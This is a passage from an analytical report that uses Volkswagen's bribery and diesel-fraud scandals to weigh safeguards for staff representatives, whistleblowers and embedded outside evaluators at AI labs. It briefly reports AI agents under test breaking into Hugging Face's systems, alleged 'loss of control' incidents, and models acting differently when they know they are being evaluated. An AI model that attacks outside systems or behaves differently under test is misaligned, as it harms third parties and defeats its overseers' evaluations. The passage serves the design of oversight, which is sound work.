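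But there may be fewer of them. Suppose a lab needs 1,000 people today and a strike by 200 would hurt it badly. If models later do most of the work and the lab depends on only 50 people, it could afford to give each of them twenty times as much, and the others could strike without causing much harm. DeepMind's organizers told Steinhorn that staff should unionize now, before companies can claim that automation makes researchers replaceable too. Astral Codex Ten suggests that such automation could begin as early as 2027.

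## Which safeguards would make staff representatives harder to win over?

Some safeguards make it harder for managers to reward staff representatives, and others help representatives or outsiders learn what managers are hiding. Volkswagen's two scandals allow a rough test of both kinds. Managers secretly paid the works council's leaders until 2005, but nobody has shown that the diesel fraud depended on paying them. A safeguard passes if it would probably have brought the payments or the fraud to the attention of someone with the power and the will to stop them.

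### Published pay and a ban on favors

A pay formula ties a representative's income to something management cannot adjust for him alone, such as the wages of his former colleagues. Publishing the result lets the staff who elect him check it. German law has such a formula but does not require employers to publish the resulting pay, and Volkswagen refused to tell one council member which colleagues it had compared him with.

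Since 1959, larger American unions have had to file public yearly reports that list what they pay each officer. Employers must separately report what they give union officials, but managers who pay them illegally have little reason to report it.

At Volkswagen, publishing Klaus Volkert's pay would have embarrassed him even before the secret bonuses began, because his official salary already matched that of a head of division. Peter Hartz hid the bonuses from the commission that set Volkert's pay, so the published figure would have left them out, and only someone who compared it with the actual payroll would have found them.

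A ban on discretionary bonuses stops managers from deciding each year how generous to be to a representative. Germany had such a ban throughout, but Hartz broke it for ten years. The ban later worked against bonuses that Volkswagen had recorded openly, when the company cut council members' pay after the Federal Court of Justice's 2023 ruling. At an AI lab, where managers may award shares every year, a similar rule could give representatives the median award of colleagues at the same level until a year after they leave office. Under a stricter rule, American auditors may not own shares in a company they audit.

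A ban also raises the price of a bribe, because both sides have to hide it. In the earlier invented example, the managers gained 10 million euros from a representative's silence and could buy it for about 240,000. If a ban and published pay raised the chance of exposure from 10 to 50 percent, the price would rise to just over 1 million, but the managers would still gain by paying it.

Neither rule would have revealed anything about diesel engines.

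### Separate money and real elections

German employers pay their works council's costs, and the law forbids councils to collect money from the staff. If Volkswagen's council had received a fixed budget and employed its own bookkeeper, Klaus-Joachim Gebauer would have had no expense claims to file for the trips and the cash. But Hartz paid the bonuses and the invoices for Volkert's companion outside the council's expenses, so a separate budget would not have prevented those payments.

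Separate funding also leaves gaps wherever management and staff representatives run something together. American unions are funded by their members' dues, yet Fiat Chrysler managers passed money to United Auto Workers officials through a training center that the company and the union ran jointly.

Independent advisers help only if someone asks them the right question. Volkswagen's employee directors could consult IG Metall's lawyers and economists during the diesel fraud, but there is no record of anyone asking them about exhaust software.

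Rivals and term limits make it harder for management to keep a representative on its side. Volkert took over in 1990, so a limit of two four-year terms would have removed him in 1998, about halfway through the years when he received bonuses. Hartz would then have had to win over a successor, though that might not have been hard, since Volkert's deputy also took cash from Gebauer.

After a corruption scandal, members of the United Auto Workers voted in 2021 to elect their top leaders directly instead of through convention delegates, and in 2023 a challenger beat the sitting president by a few hundred votes. Direct elections let members punish leaders for misconduct they already know about, but prosecutors, not rival candidates, had exposed the corruption.

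Volkswagen held works council elections in 2010 and 2014, during the diesel fraud. A candidate who had never heard of the software could not have campaigned on it, and one who knew about it would have had to tell voters that cars they built were illegal.

### Experts, public authorities and inspectors

A right to hire technical experts lets representatives check what management tells them. A German works council can bring in an expert only after agreeing with the employer on the subject, the person and the cost. Since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the use of AI, so the employer can no longer dispute the need for one, but the two sides must still agree on those terms.

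An expert could have exposed the diesel fraud quickly. Road tests of three cars were enough to reveal the excess emissions, and Volkswagen's supervisory board had the power to commission such tests but no particular reason to do so. An accountant could have found the secret payments, but Volkert, as head of the council, would have helped choose the accountant.

A protected route to a public authority depends on people who already know about the wrongdoing. The two employees who found the council's trips too expensive in 1997 complained to Gebauer, who was running the scheme. Prosecutors do not need a complaint from the employer to pursue breach of trust, so they could have acted on a report from either employee. The engineers who objected to the software in 2006 could have gone to a regulator, though some might not have because they had helped to write it.

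Outside inspectors look for problems without waiting for a report. The American nuclear regulator stations resident inspectors at operating power plants, and bank supervisors do the same at the largest banks. How useful inspectors are depends on what they examine. Outside auditors checked Volkswagen's accounts every year without exposing the bonuses, although anyone who sampled Gebauer's expense claims would have found receipts he had written himself. American regulators certified the diesel cars for years because they tested them only on rollers.

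| Safeguard | Would it have exposed the secret payments? | Would it have exposed the diesel fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay set by formula and published | Only if someone had compared it with the payroll | No |
| No discretionary bonuses or share awards | No, Hartz was already breaking such a ban | No |
| Independent funding and advisers | The trips and cash, but not the bonuses | No |
| Contested elections and limited terms | Possibly, if a rival had heard of them | No |
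| Right to hire technical experts | Unlikely, since Volkert would have helped choose them | Yes, if anyone had ordered a road test |
| Protected route to a public authority | Probably, since two employees had already complained | Probably, since engineers had already objected |
| Outside inspectors | Yes, if they had checked individual claims | Yes, if they had tested cars on the road |

The right-hand column supports the expectation that only independent information and outside checks deal with shared interest and ignorance. The left-hand column only partly supports the expectation that rules against favors deal with bribery. Those rules stop favors that a company grants openly and make secret ones harder to give, but they would mostly have failed to reveal the bribes. The last two safeguards work better against both scandals, and neither depends on the representative being honest.

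Hindsight makes these results look stronger than they are. We know a road test would have exposed the software because one did, but an inspector in 2008 would have had thousands of other things to check. Every "yes" in the table also depends on a condition.

An inspector can also give a representative a reason to speak up. In the earlier example of shared interest, a representative who had taken no money was better off silent unless the chance of exposure exceeded 30 percent. If an inspector has a one in ten chance of finding the problem each year, the chance over a four-year term is 34 percent, so speaking up becomes the better choice even for a representative who thinks only of himself and his voters.

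### Protection for lab staff who report

Since January 2026 a California law known as SB 53 has protected some employees of companies that train the largest AI models. It covers reports of danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, according to the text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A German court, by contrast, treated reports to a superior as ordinary work when it rejected the Volkswagen compliance managers' claim for damages. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report lawbreaking to the police. One of the Volkswagen managers lost his job partly because he had done so.

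The protection applies in full only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger they report must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A danger from AI that harmed many people a little over many years, as diesel exhaust does, would not qualify.

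Other staff have protection when they report a breach of the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, such breaches include misleading statements by a large developer about its own safety rules. That would cover something close to what Volkswagen's managers did when they misled regulators.

One provision requires large developers to let these safety staff report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the person who reported every month, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. Under such a rule, an engineer's report of the diesel fraud in November 2006 would have reached Volkswagen's board by early 2007, without anyone on the board having to ask about the engines.

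The Institute for Law & AI also lists gaps in the law. Companies can probably work out who wrote an anonymous report. The state can fine them no more than $10,000 for each act of retaliation, though the employee can also sue. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, and it does not explicitly protect going public, even in an emergency. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if nobody has broken a law.

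California has nevertheless shown that it will use its powers. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over safety incidents, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that 80 of them showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The European Union's general law against punishing whistleblowers has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes the reporting channel that the European AI Office opened in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, anonymously if they wish. Including contractors matters because they do much of the safety testing at AI companies.

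The AI Office also has stronger powers than California's authorities. Since August it can demand documents, get access to models and order corrections, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 40 billion euros could be fined up to 1.2 billion.

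Neither law helps much with military use of AI, the issue that led Google DeepMind's staff in London to organize. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and the AI Act does not apply to military uses. British staff depend mainly on a general whistleblower law from 1998. An employee in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels, but would probably struggle to hold an American employer to a European ban on retaliation.

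### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is a safety organization that does outside evaluations, so it has an interest in this argument, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

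In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the employee-like access it had promised in September. OpenAI, which had made the same promise, followed in November by giving four organizations access on tighter terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | If an employee who is not pre-approved makes contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
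| Publishing | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| What staff say | No comparable restriction reported | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Objecting in public | METR can question redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

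The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Apollo terms come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a blog post that quotes Apollo's announcement.

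If a Volkswagen engineer had wanted to tell an outside evaluator about the defeat device in 2006, METR's terms would have let the two talk. Under Apollo's terms, the company would have learned of the contact before the conversation began, unless managers had approved the engineer in advance. They would have been unlikely to approve someone who had objected to the software. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but the company would know about that request too.

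Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot at OpenAI. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and can decline requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will not see the complete report, which goes to a safety committee of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

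Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He accused the company of backing away from its promise. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators over time and that no standards for such evaluations exist yet.

Evaluators also have to allow for models behaving differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesels did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed how a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behavior. This can happen without anyone writing a defeat device. An evaluator inside the lab can also study how a model behaves in everyday internal use, much as the West Virginia researchers measured cars on ordinary roads.

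None of these evaluators checks what managers give staff representatives, and the labs have almost no representatives to check. The programs therefore address the kind of failure behind the diesel fraud.

### What the White House accord adds

Six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in September (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent board committee receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

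The reporting line to the committee is the most useful part. A committee that hears directly from outsiders as well as executives can notice when their accounts differ, whereas Volkswagen's supervisory board relied mostly on the executives. The accord sets no common testing method and no government appoints the auditors, so each company chooses its own. Volkswagen also chose who checked it in 2012, when outside experts called the design of its compliance system effective while its engineers were still using and refining the software.

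The accord also gives staff no place on the committee. An elected representative could receive the same reports as the directors. This would cost the company little, and he would no longer depend on what executives choose to tell him. In 2023 OpenAI's employees forced Sam Altman's return without seeing the board's evidence against him. A representative who had read it could at least have told them whether it was serious, if his duty of secrecy allowed it.

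### Costs and objections

More checks can slow decisions. Reuters reported that companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down, which is plausible while evaluators only observe and publish. It would be less plausible if a company had to wait for their approval, because Apollo's assessment at OpenAI lasts four months and rival labs release new models much more often than that. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. A company that wants the benefit has to accept some delay, at least for its riskiest models.

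Leaks are a more serious worry for the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The information a company most wants to protect can also matter most for judging a model's risks. Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models off limits even to METR, so METR cannot rule out a problem in the parts it isn't allowed to see. An elected representative would raise more suspicion than an evaluator, since he talks every day to the people who elected him. A strict duty of secrecy would reassure the company, but he could tell his voters less.

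Managers can also win over inspectors. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, which gives it a reason not to annoy the company, although it has promised to report publicly which requests OpenAI declines. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays one of its own evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 100 people have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter which says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

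Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors have a mixed record. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Still, AI labs choose their inspectors, which banks cannot do. An industry can pay for its inspections without controlling them. Fees from American nuclear plant operators cover most of their regulator's budget, but the regulator assigns the inspectors and moves them to other sites after some years so that they do not grow too close to the operators.

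Strict rules may also discourage able candidates. Suppose a lab researcher usually receives shares worth 1 million dollars a year and the median for her level is 600,000. Under the median rule she would give up 400,000 a year in office, while a colleague at the median would give up nothing. Basing her award on what she received before the election would fix that, but it would also reward anyone whom managers had favored in advance.

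Term limits shorten the sacrifice a representative makes and let her return to research before her skills are out of date. But they also regularly leave inexperienced representatives facing managers who have negotiated for years. Robert Michels described unions that gave up rotating their delegates because the job had become too technical. A right to hire experts would make up for some of that inexperience, provided the representative chooses them and not the company.
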